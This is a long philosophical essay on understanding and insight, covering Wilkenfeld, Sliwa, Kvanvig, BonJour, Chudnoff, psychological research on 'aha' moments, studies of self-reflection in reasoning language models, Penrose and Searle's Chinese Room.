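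In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld offers a more measurable notion, that one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. Wilkenfeld teaches logic, and just before an exam his students may be able to recite more facts about it than he can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. But he can rebuild the derivation from a few basic facts and general strategies. One student memorised an entire proof that a logical system is sound, and would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial line.

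He measures length with a principle from statistics called minimum description length. The best hypothesis H about some data D minimises L(H) + L(D | H), the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data given the hypothesis. For the table of a thousand squares, H could be the rule "square n", and nothing more is needed. If one row contained a misprint, the shortest description would be the rule plus that one exception.

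This example also raises a difficulty for Wilkenfeld, because a pupil who knows only "square n" has compressed every sum of the first n odd numbers into two words and still has no idea why the rule works. Wilkenfeld can answer that the rule generates little relevant information, since it doesn't help with even numbers or missing corners, while the L-shapes help with both. But this answer depends heavily on what counts as relevant, and here the relevant information seems to be just what someone with a good explanation could supply.

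### Whether understanding is just more knowledge

Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, holds that a person understands why p if and only if they know why p, and that better understanding is more knowledge. She rejects the idea that understanding requires a special mental act of grasping. If a parent and a child are both told that faulty wiring caused a fire, the parent learns more, because the parent already knows that frayed cables can spark and that overheated cables can ignite whatever is next to them. The parent can therefore rule out a forgotten candle or insurance fraud, whereas the child may learn only that nobody started the fire on purpose.

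If the child has no idea what faulty wiring is, Sliwa denies that the child even knows why the house burned down. The child knows only that something adults call "faulty wiring" was responsible. In that version of the story, the child's failure is one of comprehension rather than explanatory understanding. Sliwa also appeals to ordinary language, in which it sounds contradictory to say that a surgeon understands why a drug works but does not know why.

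Wilkenfeld's students are a problem for this view, because they can recite more facts than their teacher but understand less. Sliwa could reply that the teacher knows more of the facts that matter, such as how each step depends on the rules. But it isn't clear that adding facts would be enough. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, which Grimm mentions, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion. Achilles gets it to accept the further premise that the conclusion follows from the others, but it still refuses. Part of the teacher's understanding seems to be an ability to draw conclusions from premises, and accepting more statements doesn't supply that ability.

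*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) describes a logical notation for the contrast. In it, t : φ means "t explains φ" and K means "the person knows that". Someone knows why φ when there is something they know to be an explanation of φ, or ∃t K(t : φ). Understanding why also requires an explanation of how that explanation works, or ∃t₁∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ)). The child has t₁, the faulty wiring, but not t₂, the account of how faulty wiring starts fires. Wei's own system has a series of levels, and only ideal understanding has to meet the standard at every level. This fits Grimm's claim that the chief and the child differ in degree, though the notation does not specify whether t₂ is one more known fact or something a person has to be able to use.

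### Understanding by luck

Jonathan Kvanvig argues that luck can prevent knowledge without preventing understanding. If he is right, understanding is not a kind of knowledge. In one version of his example, a reader in a room full of falsified history books happens to pick up the only accurate one, and comes to believe from it that the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America because of their superior horsemanship. Any other book in the room would have produced false beliefs, so most philosophers would say that the reader doesn't know this. Kvanvig thinks the reader can still understand why the Comanche were dominant, because once the information is true and fits the reader's evidence, understanding depends on how the reader connects it. He accepts the same conclusion about a reader whose book is full of errors but whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth.

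Pritchard takes a position in between. Suppose the owner of the burned house happened to ask the one person who knew the cause, but could have asked any number of others who had plausible but false stories. Pritchard says the owner understands why the house burned down but doesn't know why. If someone instead invented the story about the wiring to deceive the owner, and it happened to be true, the owner neither knows nor understands, because the explanation didn't come from a reliable source. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, also argues that luck of the kind Gettier described rules out understanding.

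Sliwa thinks that Pritchard's owner does know. She compares the owner to a detective who is about to charge the wrong man when a spider walks over a clue and draws her eye to it. The detective was lucky to find the evidence, but once she has it, she knows who the murderer is. Sliwa counts the clue as part of the detective's method, which makes the belief safe. The verdict is plausible, but it depends on how finely one describes methods, so it doesn't escape the generality problem. Psychologists who have asked people about such cases have found only mixed support for the idea that understanding tolerates luck.

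The same disagreement arises for a language model that has learned a correct explanation from one good textbook among many bad ones. If Kvanvig is right, the model may understand even though it was lucky to learn from the good one. But if Sliwa is right, we must first establish that it knows the explanation, by asking how easily its training could have left it with a false one.

### False explanations

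Nobody can understand why the first four odd numbers add up to 17, because they add up to 16. A statement has to be true for anyone to understand why it is true, but philosophers disagree about whether the explanation must be true as well. Physicists often treat falling objects as if there were no air, and economists treat people as if they were perfectly rational. Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they can help give scientists their understanding. Le Bihan points out in *Enlightening falsehoods* that much of science consists of building and testing models that scientists know to be inaccurate.

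Elgin's opponents reply that the understanding comes from something true, not from the inaccurate part. The airless formula predicts almost exactly when a cannonball dropped from a low tower will land, because it is true that air makes very little difference to something so heavy over so short a distance. This reply is convincing when scientists can say how much the missing factor matters, but it is harder to apply to a model that works well for reasons nobody has yet identified.

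A theory can also be coherent, useful and wrong about its central claim. Many chemists in the eighteenth century believed that burning objects release a substance, phlogiston. They said that a candle under a glass goes out because the air around it can absorb no more phlogiston, and that charcoal leaves little ash because it is mostly phlogiston. The theory linked many observations and could be extended to new ones. But metals gain weight when they burn in air, although losing phlogiston should have made them lighter. Some philosophers still hold that these chemists understood combustion. If understanding means grasping what really depends on what, however, they did not understand why the candle went out, because they thought burning added phlogiston to the air when it in fact removed oxygen.

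The chemists presumably felt that they understood. Carl Hempel warned that a bad explanation can remove puzzlement as well as a good one can, and Henk de Regt has argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly wrong. A reader's satisfaction with a machine's explanation is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is correct.

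### Tracking and understanding together

Truth-tracking and explanatory understanding give four combinations.

| | Understands why | Does not understand why |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the truth | A mechanic who reliably finds the fault in unfamiliar engines by working out how they run | An adding program that gets every sum of odd numbers right |
| Does not track the truth | Kvanvig's reader, who picked up the only accurate history book (disputed) | An astrologer who has a detailed but false explanation for every event |

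The example of the astrologer shows why the abilities Hills describes have to include getting the explanation right. A good astrologer can follow and give explanations, apply them to new clients and say at once how a life would have gone if the client had been born a month later. These answers are consistent with each other, but they aren't true.

Sliwa would reject Kvanvig's reader as a case of understanding without knowledge, either by granting that the reader knows or by denying that the reader understands. If understanding is knowledge and knowledge requires tracking, nobody can understand why a particular statement is true without tracking whether it is true. But people can understand why one statement is true and still fail to track whether related statements are true. A seismologist may understand that a past earthquake happened because stress had built up along a fault, and still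 do little better than guessing when asked whether the next one will come this year. A test that counts only right answers to questions like that would give the seismologist a low mark.

### What machine understanding could be

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask anyone who claims that a machine understands to specify both. The system might be a language model alone, a model with access to tools such as Lean, or a model and a person working together. They don't defend a single definition. What they call model-based accounts define understanding by what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how one quantity depends on another, while ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. Either kind can add requirements about the system's history or conscious experience.

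They illustrate the difference with two programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements, and EQUATION calculates d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. In their hypothetical test, LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83 per cent of the inputs and EQUATION for 76 per cent. Someone who thinks understanding consists in test performance should conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who treats performance only as evidence of understanding can still prefer EQUATION, because it represents the relation between time and distance. Someone with an ability-based account can also favour EQUATION by testing the programs on times that are not in the table, for which LOOK-UP has no answer.

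EQUATION's understanding would be slight in either case. It represents the fact that distance depends on the square of the time, but not why. A person who knows that a falling object gains speed at a steady rate can work out that the distances it covers in successive seconds are in the proportions 1, 3, 5, 7, and so on. They can also see why the total distance is proportional to the square of the time. EQUATION can produce those distances, but it doesn't represent the pattern or the reason for it.

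Different accounts of understanding call for different evidence. On a model-based account, the best evidence comes from examining a system's internal representations, though Chen and colleagues warn that the available methods work only under limited conditions and can be unreliable. The representations must also affect what the system does, as they did in the Othello network. Good performance can mislead too. One system learned to predict taxi routes well, but its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets. On an ability-based account, the best tests therefore use unfamiliar cases and questions about what would happen if something changed. A high mark in the bar exam is good evidence that a law student understands the law because of the other things that usually accompany such a mark in people, but nobody can assume that they accompany it in a machine.

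If insight requires a certain history, a system must have had the right connection to its subject. An image classifier that recognises strawberries is connected to them through photographs of real strawberries and the people who labelled them. It is less clear what this requirement would mean for a theorem about odd numbers, since nobody has causal contact with numbers. If insight requires conscious experience, no machine without experience can have it, and Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted way to measure experience.

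Hills's list of abilities allows for machines that understand why a statement is true, because one can test each ability without first deciding what kind of thing one is testing. Grimm's account does too, if answering questions about changed conditions is good evidence of grasping a dependence. On Sliwa's view, machines can have this understanding only if they can know things, which may require beliefs. Chen and colleagues suggest that accounts of this kind could be extended to machines by replacing beliefs with representations that have similar explanatory content.

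Wilkenfeld's definition excludes machines because it compares one *person* with another. He says a computer might compress a proof by storing patterns in its strings of symbols, which people could hardly do and which would not usually amount to understanding. This is a reasonable worry about compression, but it doesn't justify restricting the definition to persons. If a machine compressed the proof as a logician does, from the rules and the general strategy, the definition would still exclude it simply because it was not a person.

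Watson, the IBM computer that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered questions by using statistical associations between words, and once named the actor James Cagney when the clue asked for a real-life gangster. Strevens objected that such a system might learn that the view from a fixed point on a rotating sphere constantly changes, but would not grasp why, which has to do with light travelling in straight lines and the sphere being opaque. He was still somewhat optimistic that a machine with genuine understanding could one day be built.

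Some critics extend this objection to language models because their basic training consists of predicting text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reply that a simple training goal doesn't imply simple processing. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The comparison shows that training on prediction doesn't rule out a grasp of the relations behind the text, but it gives no reason to think any particular model has one. Given the same training goal, a network could predict the changing view from a rotating sphere either by representing light and geometry or by storing which descriptions usually go together.

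## What insight adds to understanding

A person can grasp why a statement is true and still not accept it for that reason. In 1877 the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that a line segment has exactly as many points as a square, and wrote to Richard Dedekind, "I see it, but I don't believe it!" He was probably asking Dedekind to check the proof, but taken literally, the remark describes someone who grasps an explanation and does not yet believe the conclusion. A timid pupil might understand the L-shaped borders but believe the odd-number theorem only because it is in the textbook. To have insight, she would have to accept the theorem because of what she has grasped.

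Psychologists often use "insight" in a different sense, for a change in how a person represents a problem, which they call restructuring. Suppose the water lilies on a lake double in area every day and cover the whole lake after 60 days. Asked on which day they cover half of it, many people first think of day 30. Someone who works backwards from the last day finds that the answer is day 59. Restructuring often comes with a feeling of surprise and confidence, the "aha", which *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines* lists as a separate characteristic of insight.

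Recognising a truth through its reason, restructuring a problem and having an "aha" feeling often happen together, but they don't have to. A student who works through the odd-number theorem over an afternoon may gain complete insight without a sudden change of view. Another may suddenly see a puzzle in a new way, feel certain, and be wrong. From here on, "insight" on its own means recognising a truth through its reason.

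### Philosophers on seeing that something is true

In his unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, from the 1620s, René Descartes described intuition as what a clear and attentive mind conceives so distinctly that no room for doubt remains. To see that 2 + 2 = 3 + 1, for example, one has to see that each side makes 4 and that the equation follows. Longer proofs rely on memory, because by the last step one no longer has the first in view. Descartes's remedy was to run through the chain repeatedly until memory played almost no part and he seemed to take in the whole at once. This works for the induction proof of the odd-number theorem, but nobody could do it with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By Descartes's standard, the most anyone could have is insight into that proof's parts or its overall plan.

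Edmund Husserl's word for insight in his *Logical Investigations* (1900 and 1901) was *Evidenz*, usually translated as "evidence", though he did not mean evidence offered in support of a claim. If someone thinks there is a book on the table next door, then walks in and sees it just as they thought of it, the perception, in Husserl's term, fulfils the thought. He held that mathematical thoughts can also be fulfilled, as when someone who has only repeated the words of a theorem comes to see the relation itself. He rejected the theory that evidence is a special feeling attached to some judgements. Such a feeling could just as well attach to a false judgement, so it could not explain how anyone recognises a truth. He later conceded that even evidence that seems beyond doubt can turn out to be deceptive.

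Laurence BonJour defended "rational insight" in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998). Anyone who understands the statement that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time can see that it must be true, without surveying coloured objects. BonJour argued that all reasoning depends on this ability, because a person has to see that a conclusion follows from its premises, which Lewis Carroll's tortoise failed to do. But he accepted that people make mistakes about it, so he distinguished apparent from genuine rational insight. For example, many logicians once found it obvious that every property has a set of exactly the things that possess it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that this principle leads to a contradiction when applied to the property of being a set that is not a member of itself.

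In *Intuition* (2013), Elijah Chudnoff tried to describe such an experience more exactly. One of his examples is the claim that any shape with a dent can be rounded out into one with a larger area and a shorter boundary. A reader could take this on trust, but a reader who imagines pushing the dent outwards has an experience in which the claim seems true and they also seem to be aware of what makes it true. A hunch has only the first feature. For Chudnoff, an experience with both features can justify a belief, but it gives knowledge only if the person really is aware of what makes the claim true.

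None of these philosophers thinks that a good track record is enough for insight. They disagree about how much of insight consists in the experience of having it. Chudnoff defines intuition partly by what it is like to have an intuition, while BonJour is mainly concerned that people have access to the reasons they rely on, and Norman lacks that access.

### A working definition

These accounts suggest the following definition. A person or machine S has insight into a statement p when:

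1. p is true;
2. S grasps a reason why p is true;
3. S accepts p because of that grasp.

Some philosophers would add a fourth condition, that the grasp must be a conscious experience.

The first condition excludes people who were sure about the sets. They may have had the same experience as someone with insight, but there was no truth for them to recognise. The second excludes anyone who has excellent evidence for p but does not grasp what makes it true, such as a mathematician who trusts Lean's kernel.

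The third condition needs care because people often have several grounds for one belief. A mathematician may learn a theorem from a textbook and see a year later why it is true. If she then found a gap in her explanation, she would still believe the theorem because of the textbook, but it would be wrong to say that she never had insight. A better test is whether her grasp of the reason would have sustained the belief if the textbook had turned out to be unreliable. The timid pupil fails this test because she would give up the theorem as soon as she lost faith in the book.

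For a machine, "accepts p" can mean that it asserts p when asked plainly and relies on p in further reasoning. An investigator could then remove the other grounds for p, or put a flaw in the reason, and see whether the machine still accepts p.

### What the "aha" feeling is worth

The "aha" feeling could be evidence that someone has seen the truth, though it is not part of this definition. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, studied how such moments arrive. In their main experiment, 73 psychology students tried to solve puzzles like the one about the lilies and exercises from a school algebra book. Every 15 seconds they marked a line running from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to the solution. With algebra, the marks moved gradually towards "hot" in the minute before a correct answer, but with the puzzles they changed little until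 the answer came.

For each of the 39 students with usable warmth ratings, Metcalfe and Wiebe calculated a correlation between −1 and 1, which was positive if the ratings rose more steadily for algebra than for puzzles. The average was 0.35, a real but far from consistent tendency. Students were also poor at predicting which puzzles they would solve. Their predictions had a correlation with their results of 0.40 for algebra but 0.08 for puzzles. They expected to solve 59 per cent of the puzzles and solved 34 per cent.

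Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining insight by this pattern of sudden warmth. Their definition would make puzzles easy to sort, but it would count a sudden wrong answer as insight and exclude the student who spent all afternoon on the odd-number theorem. The ratings also record how close people feel to a solution, which may differ from how close they are.

Sudden answers tend to be right. In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) ran four experiments in which people said whether they had reached each answer by insight or by analysis. The tasks were word associations, anagrams, picture puzzles and fragmentary line drawings (listed in *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles*). In every experiment, the answers people attributed to insight were more accurate on average. With a limit of 15 seconds per question, 93.7 per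 cent of insight answers were correct, compared with 78.3 per cent of analytic answers, according to Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis*.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that insight solutions reach consciousness only when unconscious work on them is complete, so people who have not finished tend to run out of time without answering. People analysing a problem can guess from partial results. In support of this, wrong answers, as opposed to missing ones, made up a larger share of the failures in analysis than in insight. If this is right, the study compares insight with analysis that people cut short, so it doesn't show that an "aha" is more reliable than an argument somebody has had time to finish.

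The difference also appears in harder tasks. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, answers to word-association problems were right 63 per cent of the time when they came by insight and 38 per cent when they came by analysis. When people had to say what three things had in common, the figures were 38 and 19 per cent. In each of these comparisons, the odds that an answer was right were roughly three or four times as high if it came by insight. But answers that came by insight were right 93.7 per cent of the time in the earlier experiment and only 38 per cent of the time in the task about three things. The feeling of insight is therefore informative only to someone who also knows how well people do on that kind of problem.

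Experiments can also make people feel insight about a wrong answer. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, people first saw words on a theme, then tried to solve anagrams that looked like related words but had different solutions. Many had an "aha" moment about the wrong word, although these false insights felt weaker than true ones.

An "aha" about one thing can even make another seem truer. *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 300 people rated the truth of statements after trying to unscramble a word in each. Indiana Public Media (2023) gives the example "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Unscrambling "ithlium" gives no evidence about how much lithium weighs, yet people rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statements were false. The effect was especially strong when they reported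 an "aha".

*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study of claims that nobody can easily prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with "illusion" scrambled. On a scale from 1 to 12, the average truth rating was 7.21 on trials with an "aha" and 6.35 on trials without one. In a second sample, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. Existing beliefs could explain part of this difference, since someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may solve the anagram more easily. However, people who saw the same claims without anagrams gave lower ratings than those who saw anagrams, 5.75 against 6.62 in the first sample. In a follow-up, ratings averaged 6.94 when the anagram was in the claim and 5.98 when ten seconds passed between solving it and seeing the claim. That comparison includes trials with no "aha", so it is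 clearer evidence for an effect of the puzzle's timing than for an effect of the feeling itself.

Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) think people use the feeling as a quick substitute for reviewing the evidence. This seems sensible in word puzzles, where solvers' hunches have a good record. The feeling gives much less support to a claim about free will, because nobody has been able to check how often such hunches are right. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* points out that the data do not separate the effect of having the feeling from the effect of solving the problem in a particular way.

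At best, the feeling of insight is only a reason to trust the solver, just as an experienced chicken-sexer's record is a reason to trust their judgment. Henri Poincaré described having an important idea about a class of functions as he stepped onto a bus. He felt certain at once but still checked the result when he got home, and he said such certainty had sometimes deceived him. Only the check gave him a mathematical reason to believe the result.

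### "Aha moments" in reasoning models

Talk of machine "aha moments" became common after *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described how the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained. DeepSeek-AI had the model write out its reasoning before answering, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for following the required format. During training, its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its use of "wait" in its reasoning suddenly increased. Partway through a problem, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again.

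The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model had squared both sides twice and reached an equation containing x⁴. A helpful restructuring is to call the inner root y. Then y² = a + x and x² = a − y, and subtracting gives y² − x² = x + y. Dividing by x + y leaves y − x = 1, so x² + x + 1 = a, a quadratic with one suitable solution. The published excerpt shows no such restructuring after the "aha". The model squares both sides, just as before, and the excerpt ends as it considers squaring them again. It may have found a better route later, but the famous sentence isn't itself evidence that it already had one.

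It is also doubtful that this behaviour first appeared during training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to the model DeepSeek had started from, and it already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". They then sampled 100 answers per question from R1-Zero and compared those with self-reflection to those without. In nearly half of the comparisons, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate. In a smaller training experiment, *Logic-RL* (2025) found that reflective words became more frequent gradually.

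In the largest test, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) collected more than a million pieces of written reasoning on mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, mostly from small models at successive stages of training. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the reasoning changed strategy partway through, and found such a shift in 6.31 per cent of cases. Only 1.79 per cent of samples met a stricter definition of an "aha", which also required that earlier versions of the model had failed on the problem and had rarely changed strategy on it, and that attempts with a shift did better than attempts in general.

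On mathematics problems, the smallest model was right in 14.4 per cent of attempts with a shift in strategy and 32.7 per cent of those without. Some of this 18-point gap may arise because models change strategy more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro controlled for the problem being attempted, the gap fell to about 8 points. Even this smaller gap doesn't show that changing strategy causes errors, because a shift may be a sign that an attempt is already going badly.

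However, when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran the model again with an added instruction to reconsider and think step by step, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Accuracy on crosswords rose by less than half a percentage point. Prompting a model to reconsider can therefore help, even when the model rarely reconsiders usefully unprompted, but the results don't show whether it finds the reason for the new answer or merely produces a better attempt.

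Newer models revise their answers more successfully. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of words hint at a phrase. They followed each model's written reasoning from its first answer to its last, and recorded which clues it used and whether those clues fitted the answer. Where both answers were visible, every model's last answers were more accurate than its first, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8 per cent of its wrong first answers and replaced 5.9 per cent of its right ones with wrong ones. Comparing answers within a single attempt gives better evidence about revision than comparing attempts with and without revision, although some of the gain may come from ordinary further work on the puzzle.

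Models did not always adopt a better interpretation when they found one. Depending on the model, between 7.7 and 60.2 per cent of the better interpretations in the reasoning played no part in what followed. Guo and colleagues also took 60 cases in which one model had identified a conflict with its wrong answer, and had it continue with and without its earlier reasoning. It kept the wrong answer in 57 per cent of cases with that reasoning and in 25 per cent without it. The rate of correct answers was only slightly higher without it, at 18 per cent compared with 10, so dropping the old interpretation was much easier for the model than finding the right one. People stuck on a puzzle also have trouble letting go of their first interpretation, and *Insight problem solving is not that special* describes restructuring as the way out of such an impasse.

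A shift in the text may also have no effect on the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed numbers in a model's earlier reasoning but kept a later step in which it had correctly checked its work. In some cases, the model did not follow the check and gave the wrong answer. Such a check looks like recognition of the truth, but it fails the third condition of the working definition because the model does not accept its answer on that ground. In other cases, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer. Some checks do have an effect, then, but the word "wait", like a person's "aha", is at most a sign that something useful may have happened.

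### Whether insight must be conscious

Roger Penrose holds that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. He supports this partly with an argument from Gödel's theorem and partly with proofs that people seem to grasp by looking. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he considers the hexagonal numbers 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on, which count the dots in larger and larger hexagons. Their running totals are 1, 8, 27 and 64, which are all cubes. A cube can be built from layers, each with three faces that meet at a corner, just as a square can be built from L-shapes. Viewed from the direction of that corner, each layer looks like a hexagon of dots, so adding up the hexagonal numbers gives a cube.

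A computer can check the totals for as long as it runs, and it can derive the general rule from k³ − (k − 1)³ = 3k² − 3k + 1. Penrose thinks a person who pictures the cube has something that neither the checking nor the derivation provides. The person sees from one imagined cube that the pattern must continue for cubes of every size, and seeing this involves being aware of the cube and its layers. A computer without awareness follows rules for symbols that, for it, are not about cubes.

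Another argument on the same side concerns infinity. The whole numbers can be put in an endless list, but Cantor showed that the real numbers cannot. Given any list of infinite decimals, one can write a new decimal that differs from the first in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so it is not in the list. (The new decimal must not end in endless nines, since 0.999… equals 1.) A program can print this proof. According to the argument, though, an agent without awareness could not acquire the human concept of an infinity too large to list, because having that concept requires consciously grasping what it is about. A computer might still be conscious and have the concept, but its consciousness would then be a side effect of the computation.

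Functionalists reply that what a mental state does determines what kind of state it is. On this view, to grasp Penrose's proof is to be able to use the structure of the cube. Someone who grasps it can say how many dots the next layer has, notice if a layer is missing, and explain why the picture works for a cube of any size. If an unconscious machine could do all of this, and accepted the theorem because of that structure, a functionalist would say that it had grasped why the theorem is true. The experience of picturing the cube might help people acquire these abilities without constituting them.

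A four-dimensional example gives some support to this reply. The numbers 1, 15, 65 and 175 have running totals of 1, 16, 81 and 256, which are the fourth powers. Each of the original numbers is the size of the outer layer of a four-dimensional cube. Hardly anyone can picture such a cube, yet people can understand why the totals are fourth powers by reasoning about k⁴ − (k − 1)⁴ in the same way. So this kind of insight does not depend on a visual image. Penrose could still say that people are conscious of the algebra or the analogy, and the example gives no reason to think they could understand the pattern without consciousness.

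Butterfield, in *An undefended flank*, objects that Penrose treats several different things as one. "Consciousness" can mean recognising a necessary truth, having sensations, or having thoughts about oneself here and now, and a being might do one of these without the others. If consciousness is the "seeing" of mathematical truths, as Penrose at one point suggests, then a machine with insight would be conscious by definition, but this wouldn't show whether it feels anything. If consciousness means having experiences, then Penrose needs a further argument that mathematical thought depends on them. Butterfield adds that consciousness could have evolved without being useful itself, just as a polar bear's coat is heavy because it is warm, though the weight doesn't help the bear.

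In the commentary printed after Butterfield's, David Chalmers answers the appeal to how insight feels by arguing that a thought that seems to arrive whole, with no calculation, may still result from calculation at a level the thinker can't observe. The psychological evidence fits this well, because people can report that an answer came suddenly even after a good deal of unconscious work. But this shows only that a computation could produce the result and the feeling of suddenness, not that every computation with the same result would come with an experience.

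Evidence from blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, suggests that awareness and the free use of information tend to go together in people. Patients with blindsight can often guess correctly where an object is even though they report seeing nothing, but they rarely act on this information unless someone asks them to guess. This doesn't establish that a system built differently would need awareness to use information freely.

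The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it to reason, speak and decide what to do. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A machine with access to its reasons would meet at least part of BonJour's objection to Norman, whether or not it had experiences. Chudnoff's account is stricter because it requires the machine to seem to be aware of what makes a claim true, which is an experience. Someone who accepts this account can agree that a machine has the right reason, uses it in new cases and relies on it for its answer, and still deny that the machine has insight. That denial would depend on a view about which systems have experiences, and no test of the machine's mathematics could settle the matter.

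## The argument that a system without understanding cannot have insight

Some people deny that machines have insight on grounds that have nothing to do with experience. They think that machines don't understand what they say, and that nothing without such understanding could have insight. In full, the argument is:

1. To have insight into a truth, one must grasp a reason why it is true.
2. To grasp why a statement is true, one must comprehend the statement.
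3. Machines do not comprehend any statements.
4. Therefore, machines have no insight.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premises 1 and 2 apply to people as much as to machines. Only premise 3 is specifically about machines, and it implies nothing about how often they are right, as the adding program shows. Even if the argument is sound, a machine could be reliably right about a very wide range of questions, and people could have good reason to trust its answers.

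Premise 3 could mean that no existing machine understands anything, or that no machine ever could. The best-known arguments for it support narrower claims, either that running a program is not enough for understanding or that learning from text is not enough.

### Whether reliable recognition is enough

The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire commander who took his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. Water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. At the time, he attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Herbert Simon, who studied expertise in chess, held that such intuition is simply recognition, in which a familiar pattern of cues brings back what the expert has learned about it. If the commander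 had insight into the danger, premise 1 is false, because he grasped no reason for the danger.

People do use "insight" in this way, but in this sense the chicken-sexers have insight too, and so does any device that reliably sounds an alarm before a floor gives way. The word would then mean little more than reliability. Like Aristotle's astronomer, the commander responded to effects, in his case those of the basement fire. He gained insight in the stricter sense only when he learned about the basement and could see how it explained the heat, the quiet and the collapse.

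Experts who recognise an answer without knowing the reasons for it also find it hard to tell their good judgements from their bad ones. In 1913 the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan sent G. H. Hardy pages of formulas, mostly without proofs. Many were correct and astonishing, but some of his claims about counting prime numbers were false. The commander example is therefore best taken as evidence that people can do very well without insight, and it does not refute premise 1.

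### Calculation without attention to meaning

Mathematicians often reason correctly without thinking about what their symbols mean. Gottfried Leibniz discussed this in his 1684 essay *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth, and Ideas*. He wrote that someone who thinks about a polygon with a thousand equal sides doesn't keep in mind what a side is, what equality is and what a thousand is. They use the words in place of the ideas, trusting that they could explain the words if they had to. Leibniz called this blind or symbolic thought, and said that people rely on it in algebra, arithmetic and almost everywhere else.

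A sixteenth-century calculation goes further, because some of its symbols had no accepted meaning at all. The standard formula for solving x³ = 15x + 4 gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121),

although no ordinary number has a negative square. Rafael Bombelli treated √−1 as something he could add and multiply by fixed rules, and found that the two cube roots were 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. They add up to 4, which is indeed a solution, since 4³ = 64 = 15 × 4 + 4. It was more than two centuries before mathematicians had a satisfactory account of what √−1 might be.

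These cases show that a person need not attend to meaning at every step, and perhaps need not have a meaning for every symbol they use. But Bombelli knew what it meant for 4 to solve the equation. A counterexample to premise 2 would be someone who saw why a statement was true without comprehending it, and the clerk who shuffled "e", "f" and "∘" wasn't such a person. Leibniz himself thought that blind thought could mislead. People talk as if they understood "the fastest possible motion", but if a wheel turned at that speed, a point on a spoke extended beyond the rim would move faster still. The phrase contradicts itself, and someone who only manipulates the words may never notice.

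Another challenge is the view that a symbol's meaning is its role in reasoning. On this view, the clerk lacks comprehension only because the two rules fit both addition and multiplication. Further rules would distinguish them. For example, multiplication distributes over addition, so 2 × (3 + 4) equals 2 × 3 + 2 × 4, but addition does not distribute over multiplication, since 2 + (3 × 4) is 14 and (2 + 3) × (2 + 4) is 30. A clerk with enough rules, and enough skill in using them, would understand arithmetic. Premise 2 would still be true, but premise 3 would be much harder to defend, because computers are very good at giving symbols a role in reasoning.

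### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to identify characters by their shapes alone and to choose which ones to hand back when others come in. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters he returns answers. To them, his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

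Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. If a man in a story was served a burned hamburger and stormed out without paying, a program like this could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentioned this. Supporters said that the program literally understood the story. Searle replied that he could follow any such program himself and still not understand a word of Chinese, and that a computer running the program has nothing he lacks.

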